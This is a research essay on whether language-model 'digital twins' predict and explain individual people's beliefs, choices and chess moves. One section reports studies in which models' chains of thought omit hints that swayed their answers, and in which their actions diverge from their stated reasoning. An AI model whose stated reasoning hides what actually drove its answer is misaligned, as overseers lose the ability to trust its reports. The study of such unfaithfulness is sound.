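The new evidence in these interviews was imaginary, so participants had to forecast their own reactions. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, observed people's actual reactions. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then did the same task as each participant,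 using a prompt that included the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

Five of the six models showed no clear bias toward agreement or disagreement in their predictions. All six still made errors about individuals, missing the final answer by an average of between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Many participants kept their original view, which made the task easier because a model could predict their final answer correctly by repeating the one it already had.

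When the models instead had to guess people's initial views from the rest of the persona, all six failed, and they also made systematic errors in predicting the final views. Removing demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference as long as the models had the initial view. A general description of the person was therefore a poor substitute for information about the particular opinion.

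People changed their views less often than the models did, but when they did change, they changed by more. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose models changed too little. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a participant asked to imagine that rents have fallen by 15% accepts a favorable fact for the sake of the question, while someone reading a stranger's comment can ignore it. In both studies, the models had trouble predicting who would change.

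The comments also seem to have affected people and models differently. The models' rankings of the comments were almost uncorrelated with those of the people they were simulating (average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02). People often disagreed about which comment was best, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whatever persona it had. The statement's wording also affected some models' responses. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the claim that everyone should receive a basic income, its support fell by an average of 0.54 points after the comments, but when it judged the opposite claim, its support hardly changed. People's support fell by similar amounts under both wordings.

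Other people's opinions can also act as evidence. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) recreated an earlier experiment in which participants rated political claims, saw other participants' ratings and could revise their own. The team simulated 341 of the participants with 12 models, showing each simulated participant the ratings its real counterpart had seen. Eleven of the models moved toward the group more strongly than people did. Their changes also correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they represented. Wrong starting points may partly explain this, because the models had to generate their own initial ratings from demographic and personality information.

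Comparing people's beliefs only before and after a conversation misses how they change during it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agreed with a claim after each message from an AI trying to persuade them. About half barely changed their views, while the others changed a lot at first and then moved partway back. The researchers also built a simulated person with an explicit network of related beliefs, which each message could raise or lower. Another AI rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, giving the simulation 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model. A simulation can score well on this scale by behaving like a plausible person, without predicting how any particular person would respond.

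### The same people over time

A change in someone's circumstances may take months to affect their answers. Zhang and Ma tested digital twins on data from repeated surveys of the same people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date of a survey, the state of the pandemic or recent news. For three of the four models, accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point across these conditions, although the models usually recognized the dates and events. The fourth did worse when given a past date or invented news.

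This could mean that the twins failed to connect events with their effects on people, or that most people's answers were too stable for the date to matter. Researchers could test this by scoring the twins only on people whose answers changed between surveys by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) still describes simulating people over time as an unsolved problem and notes that language models handle sequences of events poorly.

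Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, studied shorter periods by creating 300 fictional employees and writing a diary of six workdays for each. Language models then rated how engaged, creative, trusting and safe to speak up each employee felt at the end of each day. On average, the models got the direction right for 84% of known relationships, such as more conscientious people being more engaged. They did much worse at reproducing the correlations found within one person from day to day. Because the employees were fictional, the researchers could compare the results only with published findings about people in general.

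Experiments are a more direct way to study the effect of a change, but they have a limitation when the aim is to model individuals. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used two of Peng and colleagues' experiments, on organ donation and green energy. In each, 600 participants faced a choice that was either opt-in or opt-out. GPT-5.4 used each person's full record to predict what that person would do in both cases. The resulting estimates of the average effect were substantially biased.

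Even if the average effect had been right, researchers could not have checked the effect for any one participant, because each saw only one version. If a twin predicts "yes" under one version and "no" under the other, researchers can compare only one of those predictions with a real answer. Showing someone both versions at different times gives two answers, but the person may remember the first, and people change some of their answers over two weeks even when the wording stays the same. Researchers would need to repeat both versions several times to separate the effect of the wording from noise.

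### One player's next move

Chess allows a much better test of individual prediction. A keen online player leaves a record of thousands of games, and after the opening most games soon reach a position the player has never faced. Each move from then on tests prediction in a new situation, though the topic and rules stay the same.

Researchers usually measure move-matching accuracy, which *Chessformer* (2026) defines as how often a model predicts the move a person played in a real game. Maia, a program trained on human games, predicts the moves that players of a given strength tend to make. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned it on individual players' games. The personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general model. They could also identify, with near-perfect accuracy, which of 400 candidates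 had played a sample of games.

An improvement of 4 or 5 points is compatible with near-perfect identification because small advantages compound over many moves. Suppose the right player's model assigns each move 5% more probability than another player's model does. Over 100 moves, it assigns the whole sequence 1.05^100, or about 130, times as much probability. A model can therefore identify someone reliably from many moves and still often be wrong about the next one.

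*Matilda* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning needs at least 5,000 games per player, and that with about 1,000 the general model often predicts better. A later system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games, partly because it uses what it has learned about other players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) explains that the system first finds which well-documented players the new player resembles, then adjusts its predictions using the new player's own moves.

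*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether models of individual chess players also work against new opponents. Hanna chose eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and excluded every identified game between them from training. Hanna trained the general model from scratch, because existing models might have learned from those games, and modeled each player using only games against people outside the group. The models played 10,000 games for each of the 28 possible pairs, and Hanna compared the openings and results with those of 1,609 real games.

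One method replaced the general model's code for a player's rating with a code learned from that player's games. This mainly made the share of wins, draws and losses more realistic. Another method started from the general model's five most likely moves and adjusted their scores:

new score = general score + c × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between two lists of 32 numbers, one describing the move and the other the player's style, and c is the same for everyone. A move that suits the player's style has a smaller angle and so gets a higher score. This mainly improved the match in openings. To check whether the improvement depended on the individuals, Hanna compared all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned styles to the eight names. The correct assignment matched the real openings best.

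This result for a changed condition is stronger than any from the belief studies, and the control resembles Li and colleagues' swap of one participant's interview for another's. But the match was only partial, and chess is an unusually favorable case. A player's choice of opening against one grandmaster is probably a good guide to their choice against another, while a person's views on surveillance may be little help in predicting their views on zoning.

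The result also doesn't suggest that the models choose moves as the players do. Hanna's system used Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, to make weak moves less likely. It also had no way to resign or agree to a draw. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) raises the concern that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human choices. A player might choose either of two good moves in the same position on different days, and a model that always predicts the more common one would not reproduce this variation.

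### Games that nobody had played before

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, wanted models that predict behavior in games for which no human data exist. They warn that it is easy to find instructions that fit one game and fail in the next. If people give between $6 and $9 when dividing $20, a model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them. The same instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. Telling the model to be "self-interested but fair" might match the first game equally well and still apply to the second.

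The main example was a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. Economists call the number of these steps a player's level of reasoning.

Manning and Horton wrote instructions for several levels and found the mixture that best fitted a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested this mixture on variants of the game. Instructions based on historical figures or personality types sometimes fitted one version well but not the others. In four new games with different number ranges, the theory-based mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions.

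For their largest test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games by combining different rules, bonuses and ranges of choices. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the theory-guided models gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as ordinary GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 against the standard game-theoretic prediction and 1.48 against a psychological model of limited reasoning. Because the researchers chose the games at random, the results apply to the whole set, not just to games that suited the method.

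This is good evidence that the method generalizes, but the mixture predicts how often people in general will make each choice, and none of the simulated players represents a real person. Building a twin would require finding out which level of reasoning a given person uses and whether that person uses the same level in other games.

The result also doesn't show that GPT-4o carries out the steps in its instructions. The psychological model, which uses a similar theory, predicted less well, so some of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps what GPT-4o had learned about people in training. Centaur's developers also tested it on new tasks, and the results raise the same question of how a model that generalizes reaches its answers.

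### What a pass or a failure is worth

A model that passes a test under new conditions is more likely to work as the person does, but how much more likely depends on whether a different process would have passed too. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the process is the same) / P(pass if it is different)

Suppose again that the city exempts tradespeople's vans from the charge. A twin that reasons about Dorota's brother, the plumber, predicts that she will move from 4 to 5, but a twin that has learned that exemptions generally make charges more popular might predict the same. If the first kind of twin would pass with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, a pass multiplies the odds that the twin is the first kind by only 1.125.

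A better test would use a change that matters to Dorota but not to most people. If her brother retires and sells his van, her objection to the charge disappears, while the general rule about exemptions predicts no change. If a twin that models her reasoning would pass with probability 0.9, and one that applies the general rule with probability 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 9. The twin might still have learned only that people care about costs to their families, which is closer to her reasoning but doesn't prove that it weighs those costs against her late mornings as she does.

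Failure can be just as ambiguous. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect failure when a change disrupts a pattern the model has learned, but missing information can produce the same wrong answer. If Dorota's persona doesn't mention her brother, a twin that thought exactly as she does would still fail to predict her reaction to his retirement.

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by supplying the missing information and repeating the test. Pohl and colleagues did something similar when they compared models that had people's initial views with models that had to guess them. Knowing the initial views removed the clear overall bias from most of the models' predictions, so missing information explained part of the failure. But the same models still ranked the comments in ways unrelated to people's own rankings. The models may have judged arguments differently from those people,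 or may have needed other information about them, such as which arguments each person had already heard.

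## Comparing a model's stated reasons with the person's own

When a twin gives the wrong answer, the reasons it writes down may show where it went wrong. Li and colleagues had people and models rate a fixed list of reasons for importance. In newer studies, people explain their reasons in their own words, which picks up reasons missing from a fixed list but makes the comparison harder to score.

### Explaining a choice of windows

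Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, studied 317 homeowners. An AI interviewer talked with 139 of them about buying windows and doors and asked follow-up questions. Another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions, and professional moderators interviewed the other 24. Each group had a budget of about $5,000. The AI interviews brought up 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 for the fixed questions and 109 for the human moderators.

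Participants then saw two advertising mailers and two commercials that had not come up in the interviews. They rated each on five statements, such as "This mailer grabs my attention", and described what stood out. They also ranked two sets of three claims about windows and explained their first choices. Deng and colleagues built twins of the first two groups with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and gave the twins the same tasks.

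The interviews helped only a little. For people interviewed by the AI, twins with the full record had an accuracy of 0.743 on ratings and put 67% of pairs of claims in the person's order, versus 0.731 and 66% for twins with demographic facts alone. Twins built from the fixed questions did about as well as those built from the richer conversations.

Deng and colleagues measured reasoning fidelity by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the person's and the twin's explanations of the same item and score the match from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant essentially the same logic, priorities and emphasis, 2 meant similar topics but different reasoning or priorities, and 0 meant entirely different or invented reasons.

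One participant put a claim about reducing drafts first, explaining that at 72 they wanted an immediate benefit and didn't care whether a window would last 30 more years. They had mentioned replacing rotted frames in the interview. The twin put durability first because "at this stage in my life, I want things that last", and the match scored 1.

Some of the scores are unconvincing. Another participant wrote only that quality of work is important when buying windows. The twin wrote about drafts, comfort and "marketing fluff", yet GPT-4o-mini scored the match at 3 on the grounds that the twin had captured the main points about drafts and durability, neither of which the participant had mentioned.

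Predictions were more accurate when fidelity was higher. Deng and colleagues compared responses to the same item and controlled for how much of the person's explanation could be traced to the interview. For each additional point of fidelity, accuracy on ratings was 0.085 higher, equivalent to about a third of a point on the five-point scale. For rankings, the share of claim pairs in the right order was 17 percentage points higher.

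But higher fidelity did not go with more similar explanations when the team measured similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts about similar things get similar embeddings. An extra point of fidelity went with an increase of only 0.006 in this similarity, which could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, because both measures are meant to capture agreement between explanations. Embeddings may be better at picking up subject matter than priorities. The 72-year-old and the twin both wrote about drafts and about windows that last 30 years, but in opposite orders.

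The twins also explained themselves more analytically than people did. On a scale from 0 for gut reactions to 4 for careful analysis, people's comments on the mailers averaged 1.31 and the twins' comments averaged 2.18, even though the twins were prompted to use mental shortcuts and avoid being overly rational. About 15% of the points people made were direct reactions to something they saw or heard, compared with 3% of the twins' points. This difference in style was only weakly related to fidelity, so it accounts for a small part of the mismatch in reasons.

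### Why better reasons may not cause better predictions

Both the people and the twins explained their answers after giving them. A language model writes its output in order, so a ranking can easily affect the explanation that follows it, but the explanation can't have affected the ranking. If a twin happens to rank the person's top claim first, it will then praise that claim much as the person did.

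This alone could produce a strong association. Suppose a twin ranks three claims at random and then justifies its first choice, and its fidelity score is 3 if that choice matches the person's and 1 if it doesn't. On average, the twin orders 83% of the pairs correctly when its first choice is right and 33% when it is wrong. Accuracy therefore rises by 50 percentage points over two points of fidelity, or 25 per point. This is more than the 17 per point that Deng and colleagues observed, even though the twin uses no information about the person.

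Both scores could also be higher for a person with common tastes and common reasons for them, because that person is easier to predict and to explain. Controlling for the relevance of the interview only partly accounts for this. GPT-4o-mini also scored relevance and fidelity in the same step, so an error in one score may have carried over to the other.

Better evidence would come from an experiment that changed only a twin's reasons. Deng and colleagues did something close to this when they took twins that already had the person's response to a similar item and added the person's explanation of their answer to the item being predicted. The share of pairs ordered correctly rose from 69% to 81%, and accuracy on ratings rose from 0.787 to 0.815. People's explanations therefore contain information about their choices. But many explanations also reveal the answer, as when a participant wrote,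 "I ranked Statement C as my most concerning", so a twin can predict the answer without reasoning as the person did.

### Putting simulated reasons in place of people's

A stricter test is whether simulated reasons can substitute for people's own. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) ran this test with 94 Indian women who had recently bought sunscreen. The women looked at three new products: a plant-based Ayurvedic sunscreen for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's formula for 699 and a Korean brand for 1,299. They rated how likely they were to buy each, from 1 to 5, and then explained why.

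A language model scored each explanation on seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and attitude to natural ingredients. A reason got +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it counted against buying and 0 if it played no part. A larger model recoded the difficult cases. Neither model was given the ratings, and both were instructed not to code a reason just because the product's description mentioned it.

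Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a regression that predicts how likely a woman is to buy a product:

predicted rating = f(D, K, X, Z)

where D describes the woman, K covers her sunscreen habits, X describes the product and Z is the list of reasons. They tested it on women whose answers they had left out of the fitting. Without the reasons, the predictions were off by 0.863 points on average, and with them, by 0.625. The reasons also helped when the regression already included how believable and how different each woman found the product, reducing the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

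Some of this improvement is expected, because someone who has just given a product a 1 will probably write down objections to it. Pandey and Jajoo left out codes that nearly restate the rating, such as a general liking for the product, but a −1 for price still partly reflects the decision.

They next had a language model infer each woman's reasons from her background, her sunscreen habits and the product description, without seeing her explanation. They put the simulated reasons into the same regression and tested it on 30 difficult cases. As controls, they set all the reasons to 0 or shuffled the real reasons between cases.

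| Reasons used in the regression | Average error (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Real reasons from other cases | 1.853 |
| Simulated by a language model | 2.276 |

The simulated reasons were about half a point worse than no reasons, and also worse than real reasons from a different case.

The model's main problem was naming too many reasons. It named 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it named were ones they had given. Pandey and Jajoo also measured overlap:

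overlap = reasons named by both / reasons named by either

If a woman mentions price and trust in the evidence, and the model lists price, natural ingredients, safety and suitability for Indian skin, they share one of five distinct reasons, for an overlap of 0.2. The actual average was 0.203, and the model did not list exactly the right set of reasons in any of the 30 cases.

Getting a reason's sign wrong causes a larger prediction error than leaving the reason out. If a dislike of natural ingredients should lower the predicted rating by 0.4, leaving it out makes the prediction 0.4 too high, and coding it as an equally strong liking makes it 0.8 too high.

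Pandey and Jajoo found that the model often repeated a product's selling points as if the woman being modeled had accepted them. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, so the natural ingredients and her lack of trust in the evidence both counted against the product. A model may instead count natural ingredients and suitability for Indian skin in the product's favor, because the product description presents them as advantages.

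Missing information can't fully explain this failure. Anyone would struggle to guess a stranger's doubts about plant-based sunscreen from her age, city and sunscreen habits. But the model's predictions would have been better if it had left the uncertain reasons at 0. It seems to have been biased toward accepting the advertising. The size of the effect is less certain, because there were only 30 cases and the researchers chose them for their difficulty. Even with the women's own reasons, the error was twice as large in these cases as in the full sample.

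Pandey and Jajoo also had a model answer as a skeptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between. Choosing the best answer after seeing the woman's real rating gave much better predictions than averaging all the answers. This suggests that the model often wrote a suitable answer, although hindsight always helps with such a choice. Methods that could not use the real rating did little better than averaging, so the difficulty was identifying suitable answers in advance.

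A model can also match people's choices without matching their reasons. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 tests in which a total of 2,073 people had compared designs for websites, apps and other products. GPT-4.1's favorite design matched people's in 53% of tasks, and GPT-5.2's did in 65%. Even when the choices matched, the explanations differed. People often pointed to specific differences between the designs, while the models tended to mention general qualities such as clarity and sometimes praised the visibility of buttons that were the same in every option. The study compared groups rather than individuals with their digital twins, and all three researchers work for the company whose platform hosted the tests.

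### Whether a model's reasons produced its answer

Even if a twin's explanation matched the person's perfectly, the twin might have reached its answer some other way. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to.

One way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint affected its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models disclosed using hints in only 1% to 20% of cases.

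Researchers can also edit a model's stated reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If changing an essential step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

In tests of 12 openly available models cited by *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the training method mattered more than the model's size. The paper also cites work in which training that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Training a twin only to match someone's answers could have a similar effect, although those experiments used tasks with answers that a program can check. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the role of the reasoning also depends on the difficulty of the task. A model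 that reasons faithfully on a hard problem may therefore not do so on a survey question.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used poker to distinguish two ways a model's actions can fail to match its reasons. The model's decision might not follow from its reasoning, or the model might not carry out the decision it states.

A poker player facing a bet can compare equity, which is roughly the chance of winning the hand, with pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after paying it. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so staying in is worthwhile on average if the player wins more than one time in six. Wang's rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet).

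The models nearly always carried out their stated decisions. When they had to state a decision on a separate line before acting, the action contradicted it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the model only has to repeat a decision it has just written. When Wang instead used a program that searched the reasoning for the decision, using phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rates were 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked up options that the model had mentioned but not chosen. A study that extracts reasons from ordinary prose could make similar mistakes.

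The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In a separate test, two of the models also had to write down the rule and their estimates of equity and pot odds. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and stated the rule correctly. Under that rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Claude Haiku made such errors in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. Almost all of Claude Haiku's errors (99.5%) were too cautious, so they were probably not random slips in arithmetic. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut its error rate by about half.

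A digital twin with a similar tendency could describe a bold person's reasons accurately and still give a cautious answer. Wang raises this possibility but does not test it. Such errors are visible in poker because a rule connects the reasons to the decision. No rule determines whether Dorota's late mornings and her brother's van justify a 4 or a 5, so the same error would be much harder to detect in her twin.

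### Whether people know their own reasons

People's explanations can be unreliable too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

In one experiment, participants wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved toward the view they had argued for. But when researchers asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, before the essay, the participants reported their new opinion. They seem not to have noticed the change, so they could hardly have explained it. In another experiment, people with a weak reason for accepting electric shocks showed smaller physical reactions than people with a good reason, but did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

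Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain their own behavior by relying on general beliefs about what causes what. These explanations are often right. Someone who says they chose a window because it was cheap may well be right, but a stranger could have given the same explanation.

A person and their digital twin could give the same reason for a choice even if it is wrong for both of them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves, so they have probably learned many of the general beliefs people hold about why they make choices. The person and the twin could therefore both give a reason because it is a common explanation for that kind of choice.

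Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when they ask. People can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory, but they have to infer answers about things they never paid attention to. Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate reports in earlier studies to questions of the second kind. Thinking aloud during a task should therefore be more reliable than explaining it afterwards, and people should be better at reporting what they are thinking than why they did something. Ericsson and Simon accepted the other side's point that people who explained their motives afterwards had been no more accurate than observers.

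They also gave more weight to specific reports. Someone who claims to have solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller goals may only be saying what sounds plausible. If the person names particular goals that fit the other evidence about how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain unless they remember having those goals.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes treating observers' agreement with participants as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. An observer may correctly guess what a participant remembers, so their agreement doesn't show that the participant was guessing too. Likewise, an AI twin's agreement with a person doesn't show whether the person's account came from memory or from a general belief.

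By Ericsson and Simon's standard, the window and sunscreen studies collected the less reliable kind of report, because participants explained their answers afterwards. Reports made during a decision are harder to get. *OPeRA* (2025) collected online shoppers' reasons as they shopped. The version of this dataset used in *Customer-R1* (2025) to train simulated shoppers has 5,856 recorded actions but only 207 reasons, from 49 people. The developers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing reasons after seeing what the shopper had done. A model trained on this data learns to explain actions mostly from another model's explanations, so even its plausible explanations may not resemble what a real shopper was thinking.

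Records of people thinking aloud can contain information that their choices don't. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to search for mathematical models of how people choose between risky options. Adding think-aloud records improved predictions on data left out of the search. For 69.4% of participants, it also led to a different type of model, generally one that combines an option's features into an overall value. The better predictions suggest that the records contained information about the decisions, but they don't prove that the new models describe the actual decision process.

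Simulated think-aloud records are a poor substitute for real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared what a language model wrote in students' place with what the students said while using a tutoring program. The model's versions were too coherent, wordy and confident.

### When a match of reasons is good evidence

Suppose Dorota and her twin both answer 4 and mention traffic and her brother's van. The match could come about in four ways.

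| | The twin's stated reasons produced its answer | Something else produced the twin's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorota's account is correct** | Both answers depend on the traffic and the van | The twin describes her reasons correctly, but its answer comes from her party affiliation |
| **Dorota's account is mistaken** | The twin's answer depends on reasons that she only thinks she had | The accounts agree, but neither explains the answer |

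The explanations are the same in all four cases, but they reflect a similar process only in the top-left case. Even there, the twin might weigh the traffic and the van differently than Dorota does.

A match of reasons, like a match of answers, needs a baseline, because many people give the same common reasons. Researchers can compare each person's reasons with those of someone else's twin, or with those of a model that has no persona. In the window study, twins' explanations were nearly as similar to people's with demographic facts alone (embedding similarity 0.723) as with the AI interviews (0.744). A match on an unusual reason is better evidence. If the 72-year-old's twin had also written that it didn't care about the next 30 years, the twin would probably have been using information about that person.

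For some purposes, it is enough to predict what people will say. A company preparing its sales staff for customers' objections needs to know which objections customers will raise, even if something else stops them from buying. Kim and Boggust's standard of representational adequacy also concerns stated reasons. But if the company wants to know whether a lower price would increase sales, it needs to know whether price really affects the decision. To find out, it could lower the price for a random group of customers. It could then check whether those customers' twins had predicted the change in sales.

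## Training models on inferred beliefs and feelings

The twins in the window and sunscreen studies often gave reasons that differed from people's own. One response is to include beliefs and feelings in the training. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that a model trained to reproduce someone's words picks up the person's tone but often misses what the person thinks. They therefore also reward the model for correctly describing the person's apparent state of mind.

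Imitation training, the usual method, raises the probability of each successive word in a person's real comment. Swapping "right" for "wrong" in a 40-word comment can reverse the opinion, but imitation training gives that word no more weight than the other 39.

### Six descriptions of a comment

Suppose a city plans to close a branch library on Saturdays, and two invented residents comment on the news. Ivan writes, "First the bus, now the library. The council should be ashamed." Rosa writes, "I learned to read in that building. Saturdays won't be the same." HumanLM's six dimensions might describe them like this:

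| Dimension | Ivan | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (how people or the world work) | Officials cut whatever they can get away with | Childhood places stay with people |
| Goal (what the commenter is trying to do) | Shame the council | Share a memory |
| Value (what should matter) | Reliable public services | Community |
| Stance | Opposes the closure | Opposes the closure |
| Emotion | Strong anger at the council | Moderate sadness about the library |
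| Communication | Blunt and accusing | Gentle and personal |

To simulate Rosa, the model receives the news story and a persona that another model wrote from her earlier comments. It then writes either a description of one dimension or a comment. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compares this with her real comment. It picks out one to three key points that bear on the dimension, rates how well the model matched each from 0 to 1, and subtracts a penalty P for unsupported or conflicting content:

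score = (m₁ + … + m_K) / K − P

Here m₁ to m_K are the ratings for the K key points, and any negative result counts as 0. If the model describes Rosa's stance as opposed to the closure, it scores 1. If it describes her emotion as anger at the council, the judge might rate the match 0.2 for her sadness and 0 for her fondness for the building, with a penalty of 0.1. The score is then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

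Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the model. The model makes four attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If four descriptions of Rosa's emotion score 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.25, so only the last description becomes more likely.

A single score for the whole comment is less informative than separate scores for stance and emotion. An angry comment against the closure and a wistful one that takes no side might both score 0.5, which would give the model no information about which part of each was right.

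### What the benchmark found

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, a benchmark they built from six public datasets with about 26,000 users and 216,000 responses. The datasets cover comments on news videos, book reviews, replies to Reddit posts asking who is in the wrong, comments on political blogs, messages to chatbots, and emails from the energy company Enron. The test posts were more recent than the training posts, so the model had to predict how known users would respond to something new.

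All the main comparisons started from the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Imitation training did worst. Its responses had the right tone but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting individuals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the response did better, and HumanLM did best, with an average relative gain of 16.3% over the best alternative.

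HumanLM differs from the imitation-trained model in both training method and target, so comparing the two can't show how much the inferred states contribute. Comparing HumanLM with a model rewarded only on its responses is more informative, because both learned by reinforcement from the same kind of judge. When both also reasoned before responding, HumanLM scored 17% higher.

These percentage gains are relative to low scores, so if the best alternative scores 10 out of 100, a gain of 16.3% brings it to only 11.6. On the emails, the model rewarded for responses alone scored 4.78, compared with 3.94 after imitation training. The judge is strict, and Rosa could have written many other comments about the library, so even a perfect twin would score well below 100. It is hard to say how far below without a measure of test-retest agreement.

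The judge also scored the models' descriptions of people's states. Averaged over the six datasets, the scores out of 100 were:

| Dimension | Before training | Reward on responses alone | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 17.4 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Goal | 17.6 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Value | 21.6 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| Stance | 21.9 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Emotion | 19.0 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Communication | 10.1 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
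| All six | 17.9 | 21.1 | 22.6 |

Training directly on states improved the match with those states by only about 1.5 points over training on responses. The largest gain was in communication, which describes how someone writes rather than what they think, and the smallest was in emotion. So there is only weak evidence that HumanLM's better responses came from a much better understanding of people's beliefs and feelings.

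### A trial with people as judges

Wu and colleagues also had people judge simulations of themselves. Participants answered questions about their values and how they handle conflict, then wrote a reply to a Reddit post. They then saw three simulated replies and compared them with their own. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the model rewarded for responses alone. Picking at random would give 33.3%.

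This is better evidence than a language model's scores, because the participants knew what they had meant. It also casts doubt on those scores, since the model trained with reward on responses alone had improved on the benchmark but did no better than the untrained model in the trial.

The size of the trial is unclear. Wu and colleagues report 111 participants, but the ICML conference abstract gives 37. Since 111 is three times 37, the larger number may count replies from 37 people who each took part three times. If so, tests that treat the replies as coming from 111 separate people would overstate how certain the result is.

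### Whose beliefs and feelings these are

The main limit of HumanLM is that nobody asked the people in the training data what they believed or felt. The judge works out their states from what they wrote. If x is the post and y is the person's comment, the target state s is

s = g(x, y)

where g is the judge's interpretation. The target therefore contains no information about Rosa beyond her comment, the post and the judge's general assumptions about people. She may be furious with the council but write gently because her neighbor is a member. HumanLM would still earn its reward for describing her as sad.

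A high state score means two models interpret a comment in similar ways. This can be useful for training, since the meaning of a comment may be a better target than its exact words. But it is not independent evidence about the person's mind, let alone evidence of mechanistic fidelity. Participants in the trial also described their own stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style, which could provide some independent evidence, but the reported results cover only how similar and how human the replies seemed.

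People's own reports suggest that models are not very good at this kind of inference. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people privately noted their thoughts while they chatted with an AI. Three leading models then tried to infer those thoughts from the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to what people had written, the models averaged 2.93 for why someone sent a message and 2.54 for how they reacted to the AI's answer. For reactions, the models could also see the person's next message if there was one. A comment on a political blog probably reveals more of its writer's opinion than a request to a chatbot does, so HumanLM's judge may have had an easier task.

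When Jin and colleagues gave the models people's notes on their real thoughts along with the conversation, the similarity of the predicted next message to the actual one rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. As with the explanations in the window study, some notes may come close to stating the answer. Still, the result supports the idea behind HumanLM that what people think helps predict what they write. It doesn't show that a model's guesses about their thoughts would help as much.

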